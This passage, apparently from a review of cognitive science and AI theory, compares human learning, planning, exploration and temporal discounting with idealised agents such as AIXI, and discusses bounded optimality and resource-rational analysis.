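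Correa and colleagues tested a reuse model, in which each call to a subroutine makes further calls to it more likely. They compared it with other models using a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, so lower is better. A model based only on program length scored 33,582, and the reuse model scored 26,987. A model that also preferred fewer steps by the robot did best, with 25,680.

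Before the analysis, the researchers replaced instructions with subroutine calls wherever possible, which changed 13% of the programs, and removed subroutines that were called only once, which changed 28%. This may have made reuse look more common than it was, although they put the comparison programs into the same form.

### Formally short or easy to process

*In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) argues that people prefer patterns that are easy for them to process, and that they choose formally simple ones only when those happen to be easy. For example, people notice mirror symmetry more easily than repetition, even though making a mirrored copy of a shape requires moving and reversing it, while making a plain copy requires only moving it.

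How easily people learn a rule also depends on what it applies to. Seven-month-old babies who hear made-up words such as "ledidi" and "wijeje" learn that the second syllable repeats, and they recognise the pattern in "bapopo". Adults can learn repetition patterns like this from vowels but have great difficulty with consonants. Rats learn both equally well, so the consonants are probably not just harder to hear. Adults can also learn such patterns from types of object, such as animals and clothes, but not from parts of speech, as in noun-noun-verb. The rule has the same form each time, so its length cannot explain why people learn it in some cases and not in others.

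Endress also mentions conspiracy theories, which need many extra assumptions but attract many believers. This example is less convincing because a believer may find one secret plot simpler than a series of unrelated accidents.

These examples are a serious problem for any measure that treats an operation as equally complex everywhere, but less of a problem for one based on human abilities. If people have special machinery for detecting mirror images, for instance, such a measure could count mirroring as one simple operation. Endress accepts that this kind of measure might work, provided it starts from the operations people really have.

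In *LT²C²*, Romano and colleagues (2013) designed a language for binary sequences based on familiar operations such as printing and repeating. They wanted it to be able to produce every finite sequence but be too weak to express regularities that people would miss. Because the language is weak, a computer can calculate the complexity of any sequence in a reasonable time, which is impossible for Kolmogorov complexity. But some computable patterns, such as the binary digits of π, look random in a language that can only print and repeat.

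In *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models*, Strannegård, Nizamani and colleagues (2013) limited the computation instead, searching only for short programs that a simple model of human thinking could run with its limited resources. Most people could continue 2, 4, 6, 8 in their heads by adding two, but few could work out the polynomial that also fits those numbers. Their method could therefore exclude the polynomial as too hard to calculate, even if its formula were short.

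The researchers tested their program on 38 number sequences from an IQ test. It solved 28, which is better than the human average. This shows that limits on memory and computation do not prevent good performance on such problems, and they may help by reducing the number of rules to consider. But a high score is weak evidence that people solve the problems in the same way. The evidence would be stronger if the program tended to fail on the same problems that people find difficult.

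### The language of thought as a reference machine

If people think in an internal language and prefer short expressions in it, that language of thought might be another reference machine. A person would then be a rough version of Solomonoff's predictor, using a reference machine suited to human life.

This would explain why people find some patterns natural and others strange. "The same again" and "the mirror image" would be basic instructions on the human machine, just as "green" is a basic word in English. This account also allows for learning, because a new concept makes some descriptions shorter. In the second maze experiment, people who happened to get simpler arrangements of blocks in the first half relied more on the blocks in the second half and preferred simple arrangements more strongly.

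Minimum description length can accommodate almost any result, because every set of probabilities corresponds to a code in which more probable items have shorter descriptions. Correa and colleagues' results count against it if every instruction has the same length, but not if the code gives repeated calls shorter descriptions. With the setting they use for illustration, their model gives the second call to a program's only subroutine a probability of one half, which corresponds to one bit, and the fourth a probability of three quarters, or about 0.4 bits. In such a code, the programs that people prefer can be the shortest ones. Sterkenburg observed that the same problem arises with approximations of M.

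Researchers can test the claim by fixing the language on one task and using it to predict another. Planton and colleagues did this by applying a language for positions on an octagon to sequences of tones, and it worked very well for long sequences. But in the mazes, the same language predicted accuracy less well than counting fragments did. The language may be part of how people represent sequences, but it is not a general reference machine for human thought.

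The invariance theorem also requires the reference machine to be universal, and the languages that fit human data best are deliberately weaker. People can follow any program given enough time, pencils and paper, so in one sense they are universal. But being able to carry out a program, such as one for every 74th binary digit of π, does not mean they would think of it as a possible explanation.

The right language would determine which explanations are short, but people would still have to find them. A language with ten basic operations has 100 million expressions that are eight operations long, and checking one per second would take more than three years. The people who solved the ARC puzzles typically started drawing within a minute or so, so they must have searched very selectively. They may have done this through habits such as looking for repeated fragments and reusing earlier parts.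 Solomonoff's theory involves no search, because its sum includes every program from the start.

Forgetting affects what people believe as well as what they can recall. Solomonoff's predictor permanently rejects any program that makes a wrong prediction, but a person who forgets the observation that refuted an idea may adopt the idea again.

People may also consider only one or two explanations at a time. In the earlier example of 0101010101, someone who had thought only of the 4-bit program would be certain that a 0 came next. If a 1 appeared instead, this person would have to search for a new explanation, whereas M already includes the 9-bit program. The flower-bed experiments suggest that people can sometimes consider many possibilities at once, but in that task all the possible positions were visible on the screen. Someone facing an ARC puzzle has to come up with each possible rule.

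## How people plan and explore

Choosing an action also involves a search, even for someone who already knows how the world works. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible percepts at each step, there are 100 possible futures after one step and 10^20 after ten. A computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. AIXI's equation includes all of them. People consider very few, so the quality of their plans depends on which futures they consider.

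### How many moves people look ahead

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) measured how far ahead people plan in a game like tic-tac-toe, played on a board of 4 by 9 squares. The first player to get four pieces in a row wins. The rules are simple, but there are about 45 million ways to play the first five moves.

The researchers fitted a computer model to people's moves. The model gives each position a rough score by counting features such as three pieces in a row. It extends the most promising line of play one move at a time, drops lines with low scores, and sometimes overlooks a feature, as a distracted person might. In games between 40 people, it predicted about 41% of the moves. Planning depth is the length of the best line the model finds, counting both players' moves.

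In one experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose from about five moves to about six, and they overlooked fewer features, but they did not get better at judging which features mattered. Their average rating on the Elo scale, also used in chess, rose by 90 points, and the researchers attributed 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Planning depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version. When another 30 people had up to 20 seconds a move instead of five, they planned slightly further ahead but overlooked more features, and played no better.

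These depths are greater than the players' own accounts suggested, partly because the model often keeps searching after its choice has settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues let it stop earlier, the estimated depth fell, but the increase with practice remained. The increase is therefore better established than the depth itself.

People new to a game seem to look far fewer moves ahead. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, 2026) had 302 people play unfamiliar board games against each other, one round of each. A model that looked only one move ahead, and favoured moves that advanced its own line or blocked the opponent's, predicted their choices better than a model that looked about five moves ahead and scored positions in a more sophisticated way. The one-move model best explained the choices of 259 players among the models compared,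 which also included random play. Deeper models did about as well towards the end of a game, when there were fewer moves to consider.

Practice alone probably doesn't explain the gap between one move and five, because the players in van Opheusden and colleagues' study had an estimated depth of about five in their first session. Some of the gap may come from differences between the models, so neither number is a reliable measure of human planning depth in general.

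How far ahead people plan also varies with the problem. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, gave people 90 puzzles. In each, they had 60 seconds to trace a path through a grid, collecting every gem without visiting any point twice. Some puzzles can be solved by going to the nearest gem each time, but in others this leads to a dead end, and the solver has to plan for up to eight gems at once. The researchers compared the paths of 65 people, up to their first correction, with those of simulated planners that looked between one and eight gems ahead. In each group of puzzles, people most resembled the planner that looked only as far ahead as the puzzles required. Some resemblance is expected, since anyone who solves a puzzle at the first attempt will look like a planner capable of solving it, but the results still count against the idea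 that people always plan to the same depth.

### Stopping at a large loss

A planner can save effort by abandoning unpromising branches of a decision tree early, which researchers call pruning. Some algorithms prune only branches that cannot contain the best plan, but they need a lot of computation and information that people rarely have. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) found that people use a shortcut that risks discarding the best plan.

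In one study, 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. Each box had two exits, and each exit brought a fixed gain or loss of points. On each trial, the volunteers had to make between two and eight moves and earn as many points as possible. Eight moves allow 256 different sequences. Some exits brought a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 points, depending on the group, but could lead to a gain of 140 on the next move. In the group that lost 70, taking the loss and then the gain earned 70 points overall. People often did this when the loss came at the start of a short sequence, but they tended to miss the opportunity when it came later in a longer one.

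Huys and colleagues fitted a model in which people may stop evaluating a sequence at any point, with a separate probability of stopping after a large loss. That probability was higher than the general one for 40 of the 46 volunteers. Stopping there didn't lower the score of the group with losses of 140, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. The other groups lost points by stopping, but did it just as much. Volunteers also gave large losses about 1.4 times as much weight as equal gains, but this didn't account for the pruning. The researchers concluded that pruning was a reflex and not a calculated way to save effort.

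AIXI adds losses and gains into one total, so it would always notice when a larger gain follows a loss. It would also avoid another mistake the volunteers made. With one move left, they could take an exit that gained 20 points or one that lost 20, and they chose the loss about 40% of the time. The losing exit led to a box from which they had often gone on to earn a large reward, but now they had no moves left to collect it.

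### Leaving things out

People can also simplify a problem before they start searching. Someone crossing a living room might plan around the coffee table and ignore the bookcase on the far wall. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) presents a theory of which details people should include. In this theory, the value of a simplified picture is how well the resulting plan works in the real situation, minus a penalty for each detail included.

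Researchers tested a model of planning with mazes in which every step lost the player one point. In the model, every obstacle the planner kept in mind also lost a point, so an obstacle was worth including only if knowing about it saved more than one step. In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the ones the model included. In another experiment, 78 people saw two obstacles after each maze and had to say which one had been there. The model predicted which obstacles they would remember, even though some of the important ones were far from the best route.

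To test whether people remembered an obstacle just because it stood out or because they passed it, the researchers showed other people the same patterns without asking them to plan, and had a third group follow a marked trail through the mazes. What these groups remembered did not fully explain what the planners remembered. In a further test, the obstacles stayed hidden until people pointed at them with the mouse, and people mostly looked at the ones they needed according to the theory.

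The theory doesn't explain how people find a good simplification, a question Ho and colleagues leave open. The model finds the best one by planning with every possible subset of obstacles. For a maze with seven obstacles, this means solving 128 versions, which is far more work than planning once with all seven. The evidence also comes from small, artificial problems. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), which uses the theory to infer from people's behaviour what they failed to consider, notes that earlier studies used simple settings for experimental control.

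### Exploring when there is time to use the result

AIXI explores when the information is worth more than the reward it gives up. In the earlier example, trying the uncertain lever was worthwhile only with more than four steps left. Robert Wilson and colleagues tested whether people also explore more when they have more choices ahead of them, using the "horizon task" described in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014).

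In each game, the player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with different average payouts. The experimenters dictate the first four choices, so they control what the player knows. The player then has either one free choice or six. The main analysis uses only the first free choice, because at that point the games differ only in how many choices remain.

The task separates directed from random exploration. In some games, the player has seen one payout from one machine and three from the other. If players pick the less familiar machine more often when they have six choices left, they are exploring to gain information, which is directed exploration. In other games, the player has seen two payouts from each machine, so neither offers more information. If players pick the machine with the lower average more often when they have six choices left, their exploration is random. Wilson and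 colleagues found both effects, and *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) reports them again in 65 people.

AIXI's equation would lead us to expect directed exploration. It wouldn't lead us to expect random exploration, because the best choice between two equally familiar machines is the one with the higher average. But calculating the exact value of information is usually impractical, and Wang and Wilson note that a little randomness can come close to the best possible performance. Thompson sampling also relies on chance.

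Choices that look random may have a hidden cause, such as a habit of following the last payout. To test this, Wang and Wilson gave people each set of opening payouts twice, several minutes apart, without telling them. If someone picks the worse machine 20% of the time purely by chance, their two choices should differ in 32% of pairs. If something in the payouts determines every choice, the two choices should always match. People's choices matched more often than chance predicts, but not always. The researchers estimated that the payouts accounted for at least 14% of the variability in random exploration. Up to 86% may be truly random, although some of it could come from other causes, such as a passing thought.

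Recent work casts more doubt on directed exploration. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, tested 175 people twice, six weeks apart, on the horizon task and two other slot-machine games. Directed exploration is usually measured by how much more people prefer the less familiar machine in long games than in short ones. In the long games alone, people showed little or no preference for that machine. They seem to have avoided it in short games and mostly stopped avoiding it in long ones. People's directed exploration scores on the horizon task also poorly predicted their scores six weeks later.

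Witte and colleagues used half as many games as the original experiment and did not keep earlier payouts on the screen, so their players had more to remember. Exploring also had little benefit in their version, because in the long games, trying the less familiar machine never changed which one looked better. Another of their games, in which the payouts of four machines kept changing, provides stronger evidence that people explore too little. Players tended to avoid uncertain machines, even though choosing them would have earned more.

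In other settings, people explore too persistently. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025) describes an experiment in which 57 people searched for a hidden goal without any reward along the way. They learned to avoid traps but kept returning to a part of the environment where their actions had random results. The surprise-seeking agents mentioned earlier have the same weakness.

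### Generalising from nearby options

People often have too many options to try each one. In 2018 Charley Wu and colleagues studied this with a grid of 121 squares, each giving a reward when clicked. People had 20 or 40 clicks, so they could try at most a third of the squares. Because neighbouring squares gave similar rewards, each click also provided evidence about the squares around it.

The model that best predicted people's clicks used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the reward of an untried square from the rewards of squares nearby. The estimates are less certain for squares farther from those already tried. The model adds a bonus for this uncertainty to each estimate and favours the squares with the highest totals. If a square next to a high reward has an estimate of 70 and a bonus of 5, and a distant one has an estimate of 50 and a bonus of 15, it favours the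 nearby square. People generalised over shorter distances than the true pattern justified, but they still found good squares quickly.

*Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* extended this to options that were similar in appearance instead of location. The same people did both kinds of task and generalised about equally broadly in each. The Gaussian process again predicted their choices best.

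AIXI would also generalise in these tasks, because a program that gives neighbouring squares similar rewards can be much shorter than one that lists 121 unrelated rewards. The combination lock described earlier has no such pattern.

### Discounting and changes of mind

Exploring and waiting both mean giving up something now for more later. Temporal discounting means giving less weight to rewards the longer they take to arrive. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found the result stated in its title.

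A way of discounting is time-consistent if the passage of time alone never changes which of two plans the agent prefers. Multiplying a reward by a constant factor for each day of delay is time-consistent, because waiting changes the value of both plans in the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting is not time-consistent, because it divides a reward by 1 + kD, where D is the delay in days and k is a constant, so value falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

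Suppose someone can have $100 on one day or $130 ten days later. The table shows what the two options are worth to a person who discounts by 2% a day and to one who discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.05.

| Discounting | When the $100 is due | Value of $100 | Value of $130 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a day | In 30 days | $54.50 | $57.90 | $130 |
| 2% a day | Today | $100 | $106.20 | $130 |
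| Hyperbolic | In 30 days | $40 | $43.30 | $130 |
| Hyperbolic | Today | $100 | $86.70 | $100 |

The hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the $130, but takes the $100 when the day comes.

AIXI's equation assumes that the agent will judge its later choices by the same standard as its present one. A fixed last step or a constant discount factor satisfies this condition, but looking a fixed number of steps ahead does not. For example, suppose an agent can collect a prize only once, and the prize grows by one point every step. If the agent always looks ten steps ahead, it will always plan to collect the prize at the end of those ten steps, so it will never collect it. An agent that multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay would collect the prize after about ten steps, as it had planned from the start.

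In 2011, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter showed that a general agent whose discounting is inconsistent over time can still act sensibly if it predicts its own changes of mind and treats its future selves as other players in a game.

Many people's choices look hyperbolic. In 1995 experiments by Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein, most participants switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as both came closer. But in many studies, participants answer all the questions on one day, comparing $100 today with $100 next month. Someone who is more patient about a choice set for next month may still be just as patient when next month arrives.

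Peter Sozou showed in 1998 how this could happen. Suppose people care equally about rewards at any time, but think that a promised reward may never arrive. The daily risk of losing it is constant, but they don't know how high it is. If they consider low risks more likely than high ones in a particular way, averaging over the possible risks gives exactly the hyperbolic formula. With k = 0.05, their average estimate of the risk starts at 5% a day. They would take $100 today over $130 in ten days, but prefer $130 in 40 days to $100 in 30. If the promise still holds after 30 days, low risks seem more likely than before, and their estimate falls to 2% a day. The $130 is then worth about $108 to them, so they still wait for it. Their answers on the first day look like those of an inconsistent person, but they never change their minds. AIXI reasons the same way about programs that stop.

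The best way to test whether people's choices are inconsistent over time is to ask the same people again later. Yoram Halevy did this in an experiment published in 2015 and found that a preference for immediate rewards was not the main reason people changed their minds. Some people without that preference changed their choices, while others who had it did not. Also in 2015, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger reported little inconsistency when people chose between payments, but much more when they scheduled tedious work. People put off more of the work when it was about to begin. Money may be a poor test because people can save or borrow it, so they need not spend it on the day they receive it. Inconsistency does seem to exist, but the usual questions about money can exaggerate it.

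### Learning an unfamiliar game

In the studies described so far, people mostly knew the rules or the kind of pattern to expect. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) examines how people learn video games without instructions. In the study, 300 people each played six games from a set of 90. Every object was a plain coloured block, so nothing looked like a key or a monster. Players knew only which keyboard keys they could press and that each game had several levels. They generally completed the games within 1,000 actions, or a few minutes of play.

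The researchers built a program called EMPA to test whether prior knowledge could explain this speed. EMPA assumes that the world contains objects of different kinds, that objects affect each other only by touching, and that the same kinds always interact in the same way. Even with these assumptions, a game with ten kinds of object has more than 10^37 possible descriptions. EMPA uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable one, then plans with it.

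These assumptions make exploration much easier. Ten kinds of object form only 45 different pairs, and a single contact can reveal what happens when two kinds meet. EMPA therefore plans how to bring about contacts it hasn't yet seen. People behaved similarly, heading directly for unfamiliar objects and touching deadly ones only a few times. EMPA's learning efficiency, which combines how many levels it wins with how quickly it wins them, was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games. When the researchers replaced its planned exploration with random actions, it failed many games completely.

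EMPA starts by assigning equal probability to every description of a game, so it doesn't favor simple ones. Its advantage comes from the language it uses to describe games, which excludes most of the possibilities that AIXI includes. EMPA still has to search by simulating possible futures, but it uses its model of the game to set subgoals, such as getting a key before going to a door. Without these planning aids, it failed more games.

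EMPA has two advantages over people in this comparison. It receives a list of objects and their positions, while people have to work these out from the screen. It also describes games in a subset of the language used to write them. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that EMPA might work less well in environments that fit its assumptions less closely. People can still learn when those assumptions fail, for instance when touching the same kind of object has different effects on different occasions. EMPA would need a broader set of hypotheses to do the same.

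## What a limited mind should be judged against

In the planning studies, people looked a few moves ahead and often gave up on a plan at the first large loss, while AIXI would have weighed every possible future. Whether that is a fault depends on what else they could have done. *AIXIjs*, an interactive demonstration of AIXI, presents the theory as an attempt to define rational behaviour if computation weren't an issue, but a brain can do only a limited amount of computation.

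The economist Herbert Simon raised this problem for theories of ideal rationality and proposed studying bounded rationality, which means deciding sensibly with limited time and thinking ability. He concentrated on "satisficing", which means searching only until an option meets a preset standard. Satisficing describes many real decisions, but it gives no general method for designing a mind that makes them well.

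### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compare an agent with the other programs that its own hardware could run. They start with a machine M and a set of environments E, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the average value of what happens when program l runs on M in those environments. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value:

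l_opt = arg max V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

A perfectly rational agent behaves in whatever way maximises the same average, even if no program on M could produce that behaviour in time. AIXI is perfectly rational in this sense when the average is taken over its own mixture of environments. By Russell and Subramanian's standard, falling short of AIXI is a fault only if another program on the same hardware would do better.

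Their chess example uses a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory, which can hold any one of 2^(67 million) programs. At least one of these has the best expected results against human grandmasters under tournament rules. A program that searches every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves, but it would not be the best one, because it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on time.

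A deadline can make a faster, lower-quality method the better choice. In another of their examples, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take two, five and seven seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The seven-second procedure finishes in time in only 30% of cases, so using it alone gives an expected quality of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The five-second procedure finishes in time in 50% of cases, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the deadline always fell at eight seconds, the seven-second procedure would be best.

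Designers who approximate AIXI usually keep its structure and cut down each part. Russell and Subramanian suspect that simple designs aimed at the ideal may be poor starting points for finding the best program. AIXItl illustrates the problem because it takes vastly longer over each decision than any program it considers. A machine fast enough to run it could also run many programs too slow for AIXItl to consider, and one of those may be better.

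Another approach is to find the best amount of thinking for each decision, which the statistician I. J. Good called "type II" rationality. Russell and Subramanian object that working out which calculations to do is itself a calculation, often a harder one than the original problem. Bounded optimality avoids this regress by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. The best program may handle some decisions badly because handling them well would slow down all the others.

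Limits can also change which behaviour is best. If two unlimited players know how many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma they will play, their only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that two limited players can do better. If each is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists.

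The main difficulty is finding the best program. Russell and Subramanian could find it only for very simple agents. They also proposed a looser standard called asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as any program on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. Computer scientists also ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms.

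The choice of environments matters as well. A brain might run an excellent program for finding food and a poor one for trading shares. A general standard could include all computable environments, with AIXI's weights. The bounded-optimal program would then be the one that achieves the highest Legg-Hutter score possible on the given hardware. This standard would use AIXI's prior to judge people without requiring them to imitate AIXI, but the result would still depend on the choice of reference machine.

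### Resource rationality

Nobody has a list of the programs a human brain can run, so psychologists have to guess. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed a method for doing this, called resource-rational analysis. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) gives their central idea as a formula, which in simplified form is:

h* = arg max [expected utility of the result of h − expected cost of the time and resources h uses]

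Here h is a mental strategy, and the maximum covers all the strategies that the person's brain can carry out. Lieder and Griffiths set out the method in 2020 as five steps:

1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind has to solve, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose which strategies the brain could use, what they cost, and how much accuracy is worth.
3. Work out which strategy gives the best balance of accuracy and cost.
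4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If they differ, revise the assumptions and repeat, or stop once the assumptions are realistic enough.

The ideal solution is still needed to measure how accurate each strategy is, but it no longer serves as the prediction of what a sensible person would do.

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) uses this approach to explain the paradox that psychologists often see people as error-prone, while computer scientists admire how many kinds of problem people can solve efficiently. He traces both views to limited computation. It forces people to use shortcuts that cause errors, but it has also made them good at using the resources they have.

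Some apparent biases look more sensible on this account. People remember extreme events well and give them extra weight in decisions. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* suggests that this may be a rational use of limited time. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise costs nothing, and insurance against the loss costs $5. The expected loss is $10, so the insurance is worth buying. Someone who imagines three outcomes at random, in proportion to their probabilities, will miss the loss 97% of the time and see no reason to insure. If disasters come to mind more often than they happen, this person is more likely to consider the loss and buy the insurance.

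### Deciding from a few samples

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, asked how much people should think before making a decision. One of their examples is a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel. The driver can imagine one way the traffic might be, note which route would be faster, and repeat. Each imagined case is a sample. Vul and colleagues assume that people draw samples with the correct probabilities and choose the option that is better in most of them.

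Suppose the bridge has a 0.7 probability of being faster. A driver who knew this would always take the bridge and be right 70% of the time. A driver who uses one sample takes the bridge with probability 0.7 and the tunnel with probability 0.3, and is right with probability:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

With three samples, the majority favours the bridge with probability 0.784, so the driver is right about 61% of the time. That is only about three percentage points more often than with one sample.

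The best number of samples depends on how long sampling takes compared with acting. The table shows how many correct choices someone would make in the time it takes to draw 10,000 samples, if they faced one such decision after another and mistakes carried no penalty.

| Samples per decision | Chance of being right | Correct choices if acting takes as long as 10 samples | Correct choices if acting takes as long as 100 samples |
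|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a random guess) | 50% | 500 | 50 |
| 1 | 58% | 527 | 57 |
| 3 | 61% | 472 | 60 |
| 7 | 65% | 382 | 61 |
| 99 | 70% | 64 | 35 |

If acting takes as long as drawing ten samples, one sample is best. If it takes as long as drawing a hundred, three samples are better than one, and seven are slightly better than three. Someone who drew 99 samples would choose almost perfectly each time, but would make fewer correct choices in the same time than someone who guessed at random.

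People don't know the probability in advance in real decisions, so Vul and colleagues averaged over all probabilities, treating each as equally likely. When a mistake loses as much as a correct choice gains, one sample is best if acting takes less time than about ten samples. When a mistake loses nothing, one sample or none is best if acting takes up to about 25 times as long as taking a sample. More flexible rules, such as stopping once one option has a clear lead, needed about the same number of samples on average.

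Some evidence suggests that people decide this way. In one experiment, people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven new ones. Their average answers closely matched those of an ideal Bayesian who weighs every possible rule. But each person's seven answers fitted only one or a few rules, and more people used the more probable rules, a pattern that resembles Thompson sampling.

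Mozer, Pashler and Homaei had drawn a different conclusion from similar data. People had answered questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes, and their typical answers were close to ideal. Mozer and colleagues pointed out that these were averages over many people, and that a model in which each person knows only a couple of examples could account for them. They considered this a different kind of theory from a Bayesian one. Vul and colleagues reply that a Bayesian would also take very few samples if each one took time.

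The reply shows that the two theories are compatible, but not that people take few samples to save time. The calculation depends on the ratio of acting time to sampling time, which these experiments did not measure. It also assumes that people can draw samples with the correct probabilities. Drawing such samples can be the hardest part of the problem, since sampling from all the programs that fit a history is intractable in general if standard cryptographic conjectures hold.

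### A price on information

Vul and colleagues had to assume a particular way of thinking in order to count its steps. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, avoid this by charging for the amount of information a decision uses. They reason that every real decision-maker is a physical system, so any processing of information has a physical cost. The agent starts with default probabilities p₀ for its actions and can change them to new probabilities p. It chooses p to maximise:

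Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / p₀(x)]

The first sum is the expected utility. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent has moved from its defaults. The larger the number β, the smaller the penalty for using information. When β is very large, the penalty is negligible and the agent maximises expected utility in the usual way, but when β is close to zero, it keeps to its defaults.

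For example, suppose a commuter takes a slow road 90% of the time out of habit, although a fast road would be better by one unit of utility. The best compromise is to take the fast road 23% of the time if β = 1, and 94% of the time if β = 5. A strong habit can therefore survive in an agent that makes the best use of very little processing.

The formula applies to any decision, whatever goes on inside the agent, but the information in a decision can be a poor measure of the work behind it. If a chess player thinks for an hour and then plays exactly as usual, the probabilities of their moves haven't changed, so the formula counts the hour as zero work.

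### Intelligence as adaptation

Bounded optimality and resource rationality keep the goal of maximising something and add limits. Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) instead includes the limits in its definition of intelligence, which is the capacity of a system "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system is finite, has to respond in real time, and must accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. It uses past experience to prepare for the future. A system that adapts sensibly is still intelligent if the world then changes and its preparations fail.

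Wang regards "insufficient" as a stronger condition than "limited", because a limited system could cope by accepting only tasks it can already solve. Wang also differs from Russell and Subramanian in holding that a system under the stronger condition cannot pick the best program from a given list. It has to build its solution to each problem as it goes, without knowing how much time it will have.

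Wang says that the definition behind AIXI addresses a fundamentally different problem from his own, though he does not call it wrong. AIXI considers every possibility and picks the best, which he notes people don't usually regard as an intelligent way to solve a problem. He adds that every intelligence test he knows of has an explicit or implicit time limit.

Legg and Hutter had already answered an earlier version of Wang's definition. They argue that adding limited resources to a definition of intelligence is either superfluous or wrong. If every real system has limits, the definition doesn't need to mention them. But if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a human. Its smaller brain wouldn't lead anyone to call it more intelligent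 than the human. They regard efficiency as an important but separate goal for artificial intelligence.

The rat example is a good argument against dividing an agent's achievements by the size of its brain. But we would still conclude that the rat's brain was better designed, and Legg and Hutter's measure does not capture that difference. The claim that limits need not be counted separately holds for measuring results, because a slow agent in a fast environment already earns less reward. It holds less well for advice, because an agent deciding how to spend the next ten seconds learns little from the behaviour of one that needs no time to think.

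Wang's definition has the opposite weakness, because it puts little weight on success at tasks. Crosby and Shevlin, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggest giving success a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people apply the word "intelligent" to animals and human experts.

### Whether the right costs can excuse anything

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes resource-rational analysis as adding a penalty for thinking to the agent's utility function. One objection is that a researcher could make any behaviour look rational by choosing suitable penalties. In the table above, taking seven samples per decision is wasteful if acting takes as long as drawing ten samples, but better than the other numbers shown if acting takes as long as drawing a hundred. A researcher who saw someone take seven samples could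 declare that the second case applies and call the person optimal. Sterkenburg raised a similar problem about calling a forecaster an approximation of M.

The best reply is for researchers to decide how to count the time, effort and energy used in thinking before they look at the behaviour. Vul and colleagues counted only time. Including effort and energy would favour even fewer samples, so their conclusion did not depend on a convenient choice of what to count. Researchers can also keep the same assumptions and change the task. Suppose that, for the decision in the table, acting takes as long as ten samples. If someone starts to lose as much from a mistake as they gain from a correct choice, the best number of samples rises from one to five. A person who kept taking one sample would not be resource-rational under those assumptions.

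*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* also makes the theory easier to test. It uses machine learning to derive the best shortcuts for a given decision environment, and applies the method to a well-studied task in which people choose between gambles. Researchers can therefore work out what the theory recommends before looking at which shortcuts people use.

The planning studies include evidence on both sides. Eluchans and colleagues found that people planned further ahead in puzzles that required it, as they would if they weighed the benefits of planning against its drawbacks. But in the study by Huys and colleagues, volunteers stopped planning at large losses just as often when doing so lost them points as when it did not. A defender could assume that thinking past a loss is especially unpleasant and count that as a drawback. Without independent evidence of the unpleasantness,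 the defender would be doing exactly what the objection describes.

*Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) describes the method as reinterpreting biases as optimal trade-offs. Even when that is correct, the trade-offs still produce errors. The driver who uses one sample is right 58% of the time instead of 70%. That driver may be making the best use of the time available, but the 12-point gap shows how much a good traffic forecast could help. Comparison with an unlimited ideal is useful for estimating the value of such help, even when it would be unfair as a criticism.

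### Whether getting closer to an ideal helps

The fact that people can't be ideally rational doesn't automatically mean they should come as close as they can, though many philosophers think they should. Economists call the general problem the theory of the second best. If one condition for the best outcome is out of reach, meeting more of the others can make things worse. This happens in Suwandi's example of the twenty choices, where an agent planned perfectly with a slightly mistaken model and got half the reward it could have expected from choosing at random.

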